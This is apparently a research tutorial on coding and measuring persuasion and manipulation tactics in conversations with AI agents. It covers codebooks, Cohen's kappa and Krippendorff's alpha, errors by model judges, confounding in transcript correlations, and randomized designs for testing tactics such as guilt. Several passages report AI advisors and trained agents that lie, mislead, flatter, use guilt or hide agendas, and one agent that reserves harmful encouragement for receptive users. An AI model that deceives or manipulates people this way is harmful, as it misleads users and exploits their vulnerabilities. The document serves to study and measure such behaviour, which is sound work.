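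Lists can differ on what counts as a tactic. Wang and colleagues put thanks under "no tactic", while the longer list includes a category for feedback and thanks. None of the longer list's seven groups covers deception, so researchers would still have to add labels for the booking agent's lies.

Theories of manipulation fill some of that gap, but they include concepts that coders can't always observe. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) presents a taxonomy called PUPPET, which draws on philosophy and information ethics. It classifies influence by how hidden it is, which vulnerabilities it exploits (such as emotions, social norms and limits of attention), and how closely it targets the individual. In one example, a chatbot offers a lonely user "the one place you come to". A person might write the same words out of kindness, but here they are sinister because the chatbot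 has a hidden incentive to make the user dependent on it.

Shen and colleagues knew the incentive because they wrote it into the chatbot's instructions. Researchers who study a trained policy usually know the reward instead, so they know what the training favoured. They can also find out what users were told about the reward, and record both once for the whole set-up so that coders don't have to guess at hidden motives in every message.

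Existing datasets are another source of categories. Shen and colleagues' survey of datasets for detecting persuasion or manipulation includes collections of film dialogue, court transcripts, reality television and about 10,000 memes. The meme collection comes from SemEval-2024, part of a series of shared research tasks on language processing. Memes involve no back-and-forth, so a list made for them may describe loaded wording well but omit ways of responding to a refusal, which are much of what a conversational agent learns.

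#### Lists from transcripts

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) began with the conversations from their experiments. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an advisor assigned to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The advisor was usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but in one experiment it was sometimes another participant. The four experiments produced 3,563 conversations.

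The researchers noted every tactic they saw in sample conversations, without a fixed list, and arrived at 50 candidates. Two people then coded 141 conversations for all 50. Jones and colleagues dropped the candidates that neither coder ever used and those with poor agreement, and merged related ones. That left 25 tactics in 14 categories, ten for the advisor and four for the person being advised:

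| Group | Advisor categories |
|---|---|
| Content | Mathematics, scientific or logical principles, analogies, appeals to authority |
| Social | Acknowledging the person's view, flattery, personal questions |
| Deception | False statements, misleading statements |
| Giving up | Conceding to the person |

Each label applies to a whole conversation, and a conversation can have any number of labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two coders beyond what chance would produce, ranged from 0.48 to 0.86 in thirteen of the categories and was only 0.36 for misleading statements. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Jones and colleagues used the same conversations to choose the categories and to report the agreement.

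This list fits the booking agent much better. "Your flight is booked" is a false statement, and the definition of misleading statements covers both changing the subject and leaving out crucial information. But Jones and colleagues merged those two tactics, so researchers would need the finer labels to distinguish an agent that discourages a booking from one that just carries on. In Jones and colleagues' data, 51% of conversations with a language model contained false statements and 37% contained misleading ones, although the models' instructions explicitly allowed them to give false information.

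Transcript-based lists have their own bias toward the transcripts they came from. Mathematics appeared in 45% of the conversations with a language model, but many of the questions were about physics and probability. The use of content tactics varied a lot from question to question, while the use of flattery and other social tactics was fairly constant. For an agent that asks for donations, the social categories may be necessary and the rest of little use.

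Jones and colleagues warn that their list may also miss tactics used mainly by humans, because they developed it from conversations with language-model advisors. Flattery appeared in 33% of those conversations but in only 3% of the ones with human advisors. Humans may flatter less, but they may also have used other tactics that the list had no category for. A list built from one model may likewise miss tactics used by another. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%, so an agent's successor may use different tactics and need different categories.

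Jones and colleagues did not anticipate every behavior through close reading. While checking the label for conceding, they noticed that some advisors had never argued for their assigned answer. The label covered only advisors who openly changed their position, and it caught about a third of these cases. The researchers defined a new label and went through the conversations again.

For a trained agent, researchers can combine the two approaches. They can start with a published list, apply it to a sample of conversations from before and after training that includes each type of user, and add categories for any attempts at influence that the list doesn't cover. Once the list is stable, they should freeze the definitions and measure the tactics in fresh conversations, as Modarressi and colleagues do with held-out texts.

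### One message under two codebooks

Suppose someone tells the fundraising agent that money is tight this month, and the agent replies with the five invented sentences below. The table shows how a coder might label each sentence under the PersuasionForGood scheme and which of Jones and colleagues' categories it would add to the conversation.

| The agent's sentence | PersuasionForGood | Jones and colleagues |
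|---|---|---|
| "It's smart to be careful with money." | No tactic | Flattery, acknowledging |
| "But you probably spent 30 dollars on coffee this month." | Emotion appeal | None |
| "A 30-dollar filter gives five people clean water for a year, which is under two cents a day each." | Logical appeal | Mathematics |
| "Another donor will double any gift that arrives today." | Donation information | None if true, false statement if there is no donor |
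| "Could you give 30 dollars?" | No tactic | None |

The two schemes nearly agree only on the price of the filter. Wang and colleagues don't count a comment on what the other person has just written as a tactic, so their scheme leaves out the compliment. The other scheme leaves out the guilt, probably because an advisor arguing about physics has little reason to use it. If training had made the agent both more flattering and readier to use guilt, a team using Wang and colleagues' codebook would report only the increase in emotion appeals, while a team using the other would report only the increase in flattery.

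The matching pledge is the hardest to classify. "I will match your donation" is one of Wang and colleagues' examples of self-modelling, but that category requires the persuader to donate. Donation information is the nearest alternative, though a second coder could reasonably disagree. Neither scheme has a label for the deadline, which would count as time pressure on the longer list. An experimenter who copied the sentence into a trial would be testing the offer and the deadline together.

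Researchers who wanted to study this agent would therefore write their own entries. One for guilt might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | The message presents the person's own spending, comfort or refusal as a reason why they ought to give |
| Example | "But you probably spent 30 dollars on coffee this month." |
| Near miss | "Some children walk an hour for water." This may cause guilt, but it does not mention the person's conduct, so it belongs under pity |
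| Boundary rule | If the message also explains what a gift achieves, add the label for facts about impact |
| Unit | One message from the agent, however many such remarks it contains |

A coder can apply this entry without deciding whether the guilt is deserved. It still needs to be tested on real messages, which will bring up unforeseen cases. For example, "Most people in your position give something" might be an appeal to guilt or only information about what others do. If two coders disagree about it, the entry needs another rule.

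## Labelling transcripts, and why labels alone do not show effects

With a codebook, coders can label thousands of messages and count how often an agent uses each tactic. Without an experiment, however, comparing how often people agreed in conversations with and without a tactic can mislead researchers about its effect, because coders make mistakes. Even when every label is correct, the comparison can mislead because an agent that reacts to people uses different tactics on different people.

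### Agreement beyond chance

To check the labels, two coders independently label the same sample of messages. Suppose they look for guilt in 100 messages, with these results:

| | Second coder: guilt | Second coder: no guilt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: guilt | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| First coder: no guilt | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 messages, which sounds good. But both coders say "no guilt" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they ignored the messages and guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

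$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the coders guessed at their own usual rates, they would both say "guilt" on $0.20 \times 0.25 = 5\%$ of messages and both say "no guilt" on $0.80 \times 0.75 = 60\%$. Chance agreement is therefore 65%, and kappa is $(0.85 - 0.65)/(1 - 0.65)$, or about 0.57. The coders achieved a little over half of the agreement that chance left open to them.

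The correction matters most for rare tactics. If each coder finds guilt in 3 of the 100 messages, and only one message is on both lists, they still agree on 96 messages overall, but kappa is 0.31.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the labels, from all the coders, were shuffled together. Kappa uses each coder's own rate of saying "guilt", while alpha uses the pooled rate. In the example above alpha is also about 0.57, because the two coders' rates are similar. The measures separate when one coder is much readier to see guilt. If the first coder finds it in 20 messages and the second finds it in those 20 and 40 more, kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.17. Alpha can also handle more than two coders and messages that some of them skipped, and it can give partial credit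 when coders choose overlapping sets of labels.

### When a model does the labelling

People can't label every message from a large experiment, so researchers often use a language model instead. The model will label every message even if it can't distinguish one tactic from another.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that warns people, while they chat, that an AI advisor is manipulating them. The researchers tried using a language model to infer the advisor's tactics from the text. As a check, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies. Their agreement with each other (kappa) ranged from 0.352 to 0.486. The model's agreement with them ranged from 0.010 to 0.106, hardly better than chance. This was partly because the task itself was hard to label consistently, and no classifier can match both people when they disagree.

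They gave up on the classifier and used the advisor's own plan instead. They could do this because they had written the advisor's instructions, which required it to choose at most one tactic before each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. Researchers who study a trained policy usually have no such plan, and Williams and colleagues' experiments suggest that the agent's stated reasoning would be a poor substitute.

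The same researchers agreed far more when they labelled the users' side of the conversations. Three of them coded how users responded to the advisor, for example by demanding evidence or refusing a suggestion. They practised on 30 conversations, revised the codebook and then coded 20 more independently, with an alpha of 0.82, or 0.85 with partial credit for overlapping labels. The practice probably helped, but users who object tend to do so openly, while the advisor was instructed never to reveal its agenda, and more practice would not remove that difference.

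Akbulut and colleagues had more success with a model as judge, at least on easy cases. They looked for eight manipulative tactics, which they call cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which sets the person against some other group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the person
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
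- false urgency or scarcity

Outside experts labelled clear examples of each tactic, and the judge was 94.8% accurate on them. It was correct in 92.8% of its positive labels (precision) and found 93.8% of the real cases (recall).

Akbulut and colleagues then built a harder set, with no obvious negatives, from up to 100 messages per tactic that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The judge's accuracy against two human labellers fell to 57.3% and its precision to 69.9%. Experts also labelled a small part of this set, and their alpha was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the lay labellers. Akbulut and colleagues take the closer match with experts as a sign that the judge had captured something more stable than lay opinion. They may be right, but 0.15 is not far above chance, and because the experts and lay labellers disagreed, it is unclear whose reading of "guilt" the labels should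 follow.

Even the good figures would not hold for ordinary transcripts, because precision depends on how common the tactic is. If the three figures describe one pooled set of examples, about 39% of the set contained the tactic, and the judge wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the rest. If it made errors at the same rates on 1,000 messages, 30 of which contained guilt, it would correctly flag about 28 of the 30 and wrongly flag about 44 of the other 970. Fewer than two in five of its guilt labels would then be right.

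### What wrong labels do to a comparison

Suppose researchers want to know whether people donate less often in conversations that contain guilt. Let $\mu_1$ be the donation rate in conversations that really contain guilt and $\mu_0$ the rate in those that don't. The labels are imperfect. Their positive predictive value (PPV, also called precision) is the share of conversations with a guilt label that really contain guilt. Their negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of conversations without the label that really contain none.

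If the mistakes have nothing to do with who donates, the donation rate in the labelled group is $\text{PPV}\,\mu_1 + (1-\text{PPV})\,\mu_0$, and the rate in the unlabelled group is $(1-\text{NPV})\,\mu_1 + \text{NPV}\,\mu_0$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{observed difference} = (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations contain guilt, and a coder finds 70 of them, misses 30 and wrongly labels 30 others. PPV is then 70/100, or 0.70, and NPV is 870/900, or about 0.97. The multiplier is about 0.67, so a real difference of 15 percentage points would appear as about 10.

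Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, credits this result to Aigner's 1973 work and stresses that more data will not fix the problem. Labelling ten times as many conversations makes the estimate more precise, but it still converges on 10 points.

Farahat also gives an example in which the mistakes are related to the outcome. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and the study used those labels to estimate how much more remote jobs paid. The model rarely labelled a job as remote when it wasn't, so checking only the postings it flagged would have found few errors. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than similar ones it identified. It tended to identify short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long postings were for better-paid jobs. As a result, the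 estimate based on the labels understated the pay gap by nearly 40%. About two-thirds of that error came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many.

A judge could easily make the same kind of mistake when labelling appeals to guilt. It may catch a blunt reproach but miss one in a long, friendly message. If the friendly version works better, the labels will make guilt look less effective than it is.

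Labelling mistakes can also exaggerate a difference. An annotator who has just read a refusal may be quicker to label the agent's next line a guilt appeal than one who reads the line alone, and people who have already refused are less likely to donate. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) uses a simulated drug trial to show how much the pattern of errors matters. One annotator undercounted side effects among patients who took the drug, which cut the estimated effect from 1.0 to 0.37. A less accurate annotator, whose errors did not follow this pattern, distorted the estimate less.

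Coders should therefore not know how a conversation ended. They should also check a sample of the conversations that the model did *not* flag, since checking only the flagged ones cannot reveal those it missed. Researchers can use a hand-checked sample to correct an estimate statistically. However, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) finds that a correction based on a model of the errors can fail when that model omits something that affects both the errors and the outcome. A person's irritation with the agent might well affect both.

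### Guilt and giving in charity conversations

In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) made the most thorough attempt to link labelled tactics to donations. They labelled all 10,600 persuader turns in the 1,017 PersuasionForGood conversations, only 300 of which Wang and colleagues had hand-coded. Their codebook had 41 tactics in 11 categories, plus nine labels for things like greetings.

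Three language models from different companies labelled the transcripts: Qwen3:30b, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Phi-4. Each model received the turn to be labelled and up to five turns before it, then chose a category and one tactic within it. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 for tactics, and all three chose the same label for only 34.1% of turns. An expert accepted 84 of 100 labels from Qwen, the main model, but saw each label before judging it, which tends to raise agreement.

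None of the 11 categories was significantly related to whether people donated. A regression that used only the categories had a pseudo R-squared of about 0.015, on a scale where 0 means it predicts no better than giving everyone the same chance of donating and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Given one donor and one non-donor, it would identify the donor about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Petrova and colleagues point out that recording only whether a category appeared is a crude measure, because the typical conversation contained four or five tactics. The largest category appeared in 72% of conversations.

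They then tested the 22 tactics that appeared in at least 20 conversations, correcting for the number of tests. Guilt was the only one significantly linked to fewer donations. People donated in 32.7% of the 104 conversations with guilt and in 56.0% of the 913 without it. People donated more often in conversations with reciprocity, which covers offers such as matching a gift, than in those without it (72.2% compared with 52.2%).

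The gap for guilt was about 23 percentage points whichever model supplied the labels. This is surprising because the labels differed so much. Qwen labelled 104 conversations as containing guilt, Mistral 35 and Phi-4 36, and only 16 conversations received the label from all three.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole gap. *RAW* (2026), which is about chatbots that refuse requests, calculates how many labels would have to be wrong, in the worst case, to reverse an estimate. By the same calculation, about 41 of the 104 guilt labels would have to be wrong, and all 41 of those conversations would have to have ended without a donation. The models agreed so rarely that this many wrong labels are quite possible. But 30.2% of people donated in the 63 conversations that only Qwen flagged, which are the most likely to be mislabelled.

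### Guilt as a response to refusal

Petrova and colleagues suggest that guilt may backfire because people resist when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose. They acknowledge that the resistance may instead come first, and that persuaders may turn to guilt once they sense it. Communication researchers have repeatedly found that after a refusal, people's next message is ruder and more aggressive.

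This alone could produce the gap. Imagine 600 willing people, of whom 75% donate, and 400 reluctant people, of whom 20% donate. Guilt has no effect on anyone, but persuaders use it on 20 of the willing people and 80 of the reluctant ones.

| | Donated after guilt | Donated without guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Willing people | 15 of 20 (75%) | 435 of 580 (75%) |
| Reluctant people | 16 of 80 (20%) | 64 of 320 (20%) |
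| Everyone | 31 of 100 (31%) | 499 of 900 (55%) |

Guilt makes no difference in either of the first two rows, but the bottom row shows a 24-point drop, almost the same as in the real data. Even if guilt had raised everyone's chance of giving by 10 points, 41% would have donated after guilt, still well below the 55% who donated without it.

Statisticians call this confounding. Let $G$ be 1 if the conversation contains guilt and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ record whether a person would donate with and without guilt. Then

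$$E[Y \mid G{=}1] - E[Y \mid G{=}0] = \underbrace{E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid G{=}1]}_{\text{effect of guilt}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid G{=}1] - E[Y_0 \mid G{=}0]}_{\text{difference in willingness}}.$$

Researchers can measure only the left-hand side from transcripts. In the invented example, the effect is zero and the difference in willingness is −24 points. If researchers decide at random who receives a guilt appeal, the difference in willingness is zero on average, so the left-hand side equals the effect on average.

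The timing of guilt in the real conversations fits this explanation. Petrova and colleagues divided the 104 conversations by when guilt first appeared:

| First appeal to guilt | Conversations | Donated |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Middle | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |
| Never | 913 | 56.0% |

A persuader who turns to guilt late has probably already heard several refusals, so one would expect a low donation rate even if guilt had no effect. Early guilt gives a fairer comparison because the persuader has had less time to notice resistance. For early guilt, the gap shrinks to 10 points, and after correction only the late group differs significantly from conversations without guilt. But with 37 conversations, the early gap could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 26 points to a rise of about 6. Guilt may also do more damage late in a conversation, when there is little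 time to repair it. These results make confounding more plausible, but they do not show that guilt is harmless.

Adjusting for the listener's mood also fails to isolate the effect of guilt. Petrova and colleagues had Qwen rate how positive the listener sounded and how interested in donating. With the averages of both ratings held constant, the odds of a donation were still 40% lower in conversations that used guilt. But the averages cover the whole conversation, including whatever the listener wrote after the guilt. If guilt annoys people, the adjustment therefore removes part of its effect. Some confounding also remains if listeners were reluctant for reasons they never expressed. The 40% estimate could be too small or too large.

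Replies to turns that used guilt are ambiguous for the same reason. Their average sentiment was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, against 0.37 for replies to persuasive turns in general. Guilt may have lowered the sentiment, or it may already have been low. A better test would compare the listener's last message before the guilt with the first one after it, and make the same comparison for similar listeners who received something else.

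Reciprocity may look effective for the opposite reason. Petrova and colleagues quote an example from a successful conversation that begins "That's great! Every bit helps", so the listener had apparently just agreed to donate. If persuaders mostly offer to match a gift after someone has promised one, these offers will correlate with donations even if they cause none.

Studies of a text-message counselling service have tried to separate the effects of a counsellor's behaviour from those of the circumstances. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020) notes that people in especially difficult situations may change how a counsellor behaves and also give worse ratings whatever the counsellor does. Counsellors there can't choose whom they talk to, so the researchers compared counsellors instead of conversations. They measured habits in half of each counsellor's conversations and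 ratings in the other half. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020) likewise warns that some links within single conversations reflect circumstances and not the counsellor's behaviour.

The released PersuasionForGood data do not identify individual workers, so researchers cannot use this method on them. They could use it on AI agents by training several versions and randomly assigning each person to one. But the versions would differ in many behaviours at once, and a single trained policy would have no other versions to be compared with.

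#### Agents that press on and agents that back off

The direction of the bias depends on how the agent reacts to people. The manipulative advisor in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* had instructions to back off when someone resisted. Its tactics would therefore appear more often in conversations with agreeable people, and a comparison of transcripts would make them look more effective than they were. Williams and colleagues' agents learned to reserve harmful encouragement for users who would reward it, which would bias the comparison in the same direction.

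Among participants who saw the interface's warnings, those who more often continued without pushing back moved further toward the advisor's goal, with a correlation of 0.28. The researchers treat this only as a source of hypotheses, because participants chose their own responses. The same caution applies to correlations between tactics and outcomes when an agent chooses its own tactics.

### Two prompts and eight tactics

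Akbulut and colleagues report both a randomised comparison and a set of correlations, and the randomised comparison deserves much more trust. About a third of their 10,101 participants saw static cards. The rest talked for at least five exchanges with the model, which was prompted either to use specific manipulative tactics ("explicit steering") or only to pursue its hidden goal ("non-explicit steering").

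In public policy, explicit steering raised the share of responses with at least one of the eight tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but participants' reactions hardly differed:

| Public policy outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief became stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Belief flipped to the other side | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
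| Donated part of their bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The first row covers people who began neutral or on the side that the model or cards argued for, and the second covers people who began on the opposite side. A belief counted as stronger only if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

Each participant's model received one of the two prompts at random, so resistance can't explain these results. The prompts differed significantly in only three of 12 comparisons, which covered four outcomes each in public policy, finance and health. One of the three differences was in finance and two were in health, and all favoured explicit steering. The largest was for flipped beliefs in health, at about 55% with explicit steering and 41% with the other prompt. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in public policy, the subject on which they had validated the judge, so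 the study doesn't show how the use of tactics differed in finance and health, where the outcomes differed most.

The lack of a significant difference in public policy also does not rule out small effects. With about 1,200 people per group, the donation figures are compatible with a difference of nearly 3 percentage points in either direction.

The study randomly assigned participants to prompts, not to individual tactics. The non-explicit prompt also included an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant, so the versions may have differed in honesty as well as in how often they used the eight tactics. Dividing the change in outcomes by the change in tactic use would give the effect of the tactics only if the prompts affected people solely through those tactics, which is hard to believe when a prompt shapes the whole conversation. It would also give one number for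 a mixture of eight tactics, with no way to divide it among them.

For individual tactics, Akbulut and colleagues measured only correlations between each tactic's appearance in a conversation and the outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change toward the model's side, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people and institutions correlated with more change in belief. They describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. They also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

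These correlations have the same weakness as the ones from charity conversations. A model may appeal to fear or guilt when a participant keeps objecting, and that participant was already less likely to be persuaded. The policy under discussion could also affect both the tactics used and the outcome. For example, an argument against tax breaks for private schools can easily include criticism of the wealthy, and may persuade people for reasons unrelated to maligning anyone.

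The association between guilt and failure in both studies, one with human persuaders and one with an AI model, does not show that guilt causes failure. If people and models both resort to guilt when they are losing, both studies would show this pattern whatever effect guilt has. The gap in the charity data held up with three sets of labels, but all three models labelled the same conversations, so the same confounding affects every set.

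### Using labels to choose what to test

Labels are much better suited to showing what training changed. Suppose a judge finds 90% of the conversations that contain guilt and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If guilt rises from 5% to 60% of the fundraising agent's conversations after training, the judge will report a rise of $(0.90 - 0.05) \times 55$, or about 47 points. That is less than the true rise of 55 points, but still easy to see. The judge must make mistakes at the same rates on transcripts from before and after training, so it shouldn't be told which version of the agent wrote them, and people should check its labels on both sets.

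A large rise in a tactic's frequency shows that the tactic earned reward in training, or at least accompanied something that did. It doesn't show how people will react, and the model may use the tactic at a different rate with real people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their public policy participants with simulated ones, the share of responses with manipulative tactics was 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% without it, more than double the shares with real people. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants interact with the model.

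Researchers can therefore use frequency to decide which tactics to test in an experiment. The obvious choices are tactics that became much more common after training and rare ones that the agent uses only with particular users. Correlations with success can add candidates, as long as researchers don't discard tactics that correlate negatively. A tactic that the agent uses only on the most stubborn listeners could be its most effective and still appear mainly in conversations that fail.

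Neither measure can rank tactics by their effect. The figures from charity conversations would lead a fundraiser to drop guilt and offer to match every gift, which might be good advice. But the same figures could arise if guilt won over a few reluctant donors and matching offers went only to people who had already agreed. To find out, researchers have to assign tactics at random instead of letting the agent choose them.

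## Turning a label into something that can be assigned to people

Researchers can't randomly assign an appeal to guilt by itself. They can assign a message, or the instructions an agent follows while writing one, but either introduces other features too. A message that appeals to guilt about someone's coffee spending also has a length and a tone, and may mention a price. If more people donate after reading it, any of these features could be the reason, even though researchers assigned the message at random.

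### What random assignment leaves open

Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call a property such as guilt a latent treatment, because researchers can change it only by changing the text. Suppose person $i$ reads text $X_i$. The codebook turns the text into a label, $Z_i = g(X_i)$, which is 1 if the text contains the tactic and 0 if it doesn't. A second function, which nobody knows, picks out every other feature that affects readers, $B_i = h(X_i)$. The person's response is then $Y_i(Z_i, B_i)$, and the average effect of the tactic is

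$$\text{ATE} = \sum_b \big(E[Y_i(1,b)] - E[Y_i(0,b)]\big)\Pr(B_i = b).$$

Each term compares texts that differ in the tactic but have the same other features $b$. The sum weights each comparison by how common $b$ is.

Researchers can't calculate this directly, because they don't know $B_i$. They can calculate the average response to texts with the tactic minus the average response to texts without it. Fong and Grimmer show that the two quantities are equal if four conditions hold:

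1. People respond only to the text they received themselves, and not to what other participants read.
2. Chance decides who reads which text, and every text has some chance of being read: $Y_i(x) \perp X_i$ and $\Pr(X_i = x) > 0$.
3. The tactic and the other features together account for the average response, and the tactic is sometimes present and sometimes absent alongside each set of other features: $0 < \Pr(Z_i = 1 \mid B_i = b) < 1$.
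4. Either the other features are equally common with and without the tactic, $\Pr(Z_i, B_i) = \Pr(Z_i)\Pr(B_i)$, or they make no difference to the average response, $E[Y_i(z,b)] = E[Y_i(z,b')]$.

Random assignment takes care of the second condition but not the fourth. Suppose that guilt has no effect on giving, while naming a price raises giving from 20% to 30%. If 80% of the messages with guilt name a price and only 30% of the others do, 28% of people will donate after guilt and 23% without it. Guilt will seem to add 5 points. When the other feature has the same effect with and without the tactic, the error is

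$$\text{effect of the feature} \times \big[\Pr(B{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - \Pr(B{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)\big],$$

which here is $10 \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 5$ points. A feature that never affects giving does no harm, and neither does one that is equally common in both sets of messages. Adding participants doesn't help, because the error comes from the texts. In Fong and Grimmer's own invented example, negative campaign advertisements lower turnout by 8 points, but a randomised comparison of advertisements gives 10.7.

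This bundling is common in published work. Fong and Grimmer reviewed articles with text treatments in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019, and judged that two-thirds of the 29 survey experiments were vulnerable to it. In one field study, researchers compared an ethnic appeal to vote with a message about recycling. Only the ethnic appeal urged people to vote and reminded them when the election was, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ethnic content.

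In an earlier paper, *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora* (2016), Fong and Grimmer claimed that randomly assigning texts was sufficient. Their proof assumed away bundling by assuming that the listed features capture everything in a text that matters to the reader, or $Y_i(X_j) = Y_i(g(X_j))$. The paper also requires every combination of the listed features to have some chance of appearing. Researchers can check this before they recruit anyone. If every guilt message in the set also mentions a deadline, no amount of data will separate the effect of guilt from that of time pressure.

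### Discovery and testing on different data

Researchers also have to settle the codebook $g$ before they look at the results. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) explains why researchers shouldn't derive categories from the same data they use to estimate effects. An experiment normally assumes that one person's result doesn't depend on which treatment another person received. Deriving the categories from the results breaks this assumption, because a different random assignment of treatments would have produced different categories and changed everyone's coded data.

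The published version of the paper, by Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), includes a small example in which the texts are people's answers. Two people will write about a candidate's morals if treated and about taxes if not. Two others will write about polarization if treated and about immigration if not. If the first pair gets the treatment, researchers see only morals and immigration, and build a codebook with two categories. If the second pair gets it, they see only taxes and polarization. Any other draw shows them all four. The accuracy of the estimate over repeated experiments is therefore not well defined, because each repetition may produce different categories and so estimate something different.

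Researchers can also mistake a chance pattern for a tactic. If they notice that many of the messages that raised the most money are gently reproachful, and define a new tactic of gentle guilt to fit, the same data will appear to support the tactic even if it has no effect. If they run independent tests on 20 irrelevant features, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

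Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data randomly, as in Modarressi and colleagues' procedure. Researchers revise the codebook on one part and estimate the effects once on the other. Fong and Grimmer did this in 2016 with 5,303 ratings of political candidates' biographies. They discovered features in one half and estimated effects in the other, finding lower ratings for lawyers and higher ratings for candidates with military service. Estimates from half the data are less precise, with about 1.4 times the standard error of estimates from all of it.

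With a trained agent, researchers can mostly avoid using human participants for discovery, because they can find the categories in transcripts with simulated users and then estimate effects on new human participants. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, recommend a similar sequence. They use a neural network to find phrases that predict how people react, and they advise testing those phrases in a separate controlled experiment where possible, because the network's estimates depend on strong assumptions about text features that occur together. For example, if mentioning dates seems to get complaints answered on time, researchers can write two complaints that differ only in whether they mention dates.

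A team can lose this separation by piloting 20 wordings, keeping the one that raised the most money and counting the pilot participants in the final result. That wording probably did best partly by luck, so the estimate will be too high. The team should therefore exclude pilot participants from the final analysis and archive the codebook, the messages and the analysis plan before the trial begins. Splitting the data also doesn't remove bundling. If guilt and prices appear together in the messages, they will appear together in the fresh data too.

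### Four ways to deliver a tactic

Researchers can expose people to a tactic in at least four ways. Controlling the text more tightly usually makes it less like what the trained agent produces.

| Construction | What chance assigns | Control over the text | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written pairs | One of two prepared messages | High | Low, as the text can't respond to the person |
| Model rewriting | The agent's message or an edited copy | Fairly high, if people check the edits | The agent's own material, but no live conversation |
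| Instruction to use the tactic | The agent's instructions | Low | A live conversation, but the tactic comes on command |
| Instruction to avoid it | The agent's instructions | Low | The agent's usual behaviour, apart from the ban |

#### Written pairs

The simplest pair of messages is a donation request with and without one added sentence. But the added sentence makes the message longer and may contain a fact. Suppose both versions begin "A 30-dollar filter gives five people clean water for a year" and end "Could you give 30 dollars?" Between these, the guilt version says, "You probably spent that much on coffee this month and hardly noticed it." If the other version has nothing there, the trial tests the reproach together with a comparison that makes 30 dollars look small.

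A better comparison sentence is "That is about what many people in this country spend on coffee monthly." Both sentences have 13 words and mention the cost of coffee, but only the original turns the reader's own spending into a reproach. The match is still imperfect because the comparison sentence describes what other people do, which may have its own effect. To check for this, researchers can add a third group that reads neither sentence. If that group gives the same amount as the group that reads the comparison sentence, the comparison sentence probably has little effect.

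Tone is harder to match than length, because it may be part of the tactic. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for the tone of a negative advertisement, because the tone is a consequence of the attack. In their analysis of Donald Trump's tweets, attacks on the media or Hillary Clinton lowered ratings among Democrats by 45 points on a scale from −200 to 200, and by 34 points after adjusting for positive wording. The right figure depends on whether harsh wording is part of an attack. Researchers should settle the same question for guilt in the codebook. If the definition covers any reproach, however kindly phrased, they can write warm and cold versions of both messages.

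#### Model rewriting

Researchers can take real messages from the agent's transcripts and have a language model remove the appeal to guilt, instead of inventing new messages. This keeps the agent's vocabulary and phrasing. However, the editing model may also shorten the message, tidy the prose or drop a fact that was in the same sentence as the appeal. For example, editing "For the price of your coffee, a child could drink clean water for a month" could easily remove the information about water.

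Researchers can tell the model which facts and what length to preserve, and have people compare the versions. They should also have the same model reword the original while keeping everything in it, so that both versions are equally polished. It helps to add guilt to some messages and remove it from others. If adding guilt raises giving by 5 points and removing it changes nothing, either the edits are altering something else or the effect depends on what surrounds the guilt.

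#### An instruction to use the tactic

In a live trial, the agent talks with each participant, and researchers randomize whether its instructions include a line such as "make the person feel guilty about refusing". Argyle et al. (2025) propose that language models can work like a well-trained confederate, an accomplice who plays a part in a laboratory experiment, by varying the argument while keeping tone, style and format constant.

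Researchers need to check that everything else stayed constant, because one line of instruction can change a whole conversation. The agent may write longer messages, become ruder, ask for money more often or replace facts with appeals to guilt. Giving both versions the same fact sheet, word limit and number of turns reduces these differences. Giving the comparison agent a neutral instruction of similar length also helps, since an extra instruction may lead an agent to neglect its others. Researchers can make the two groups of conversations similar on average, but they can't make every pair match.

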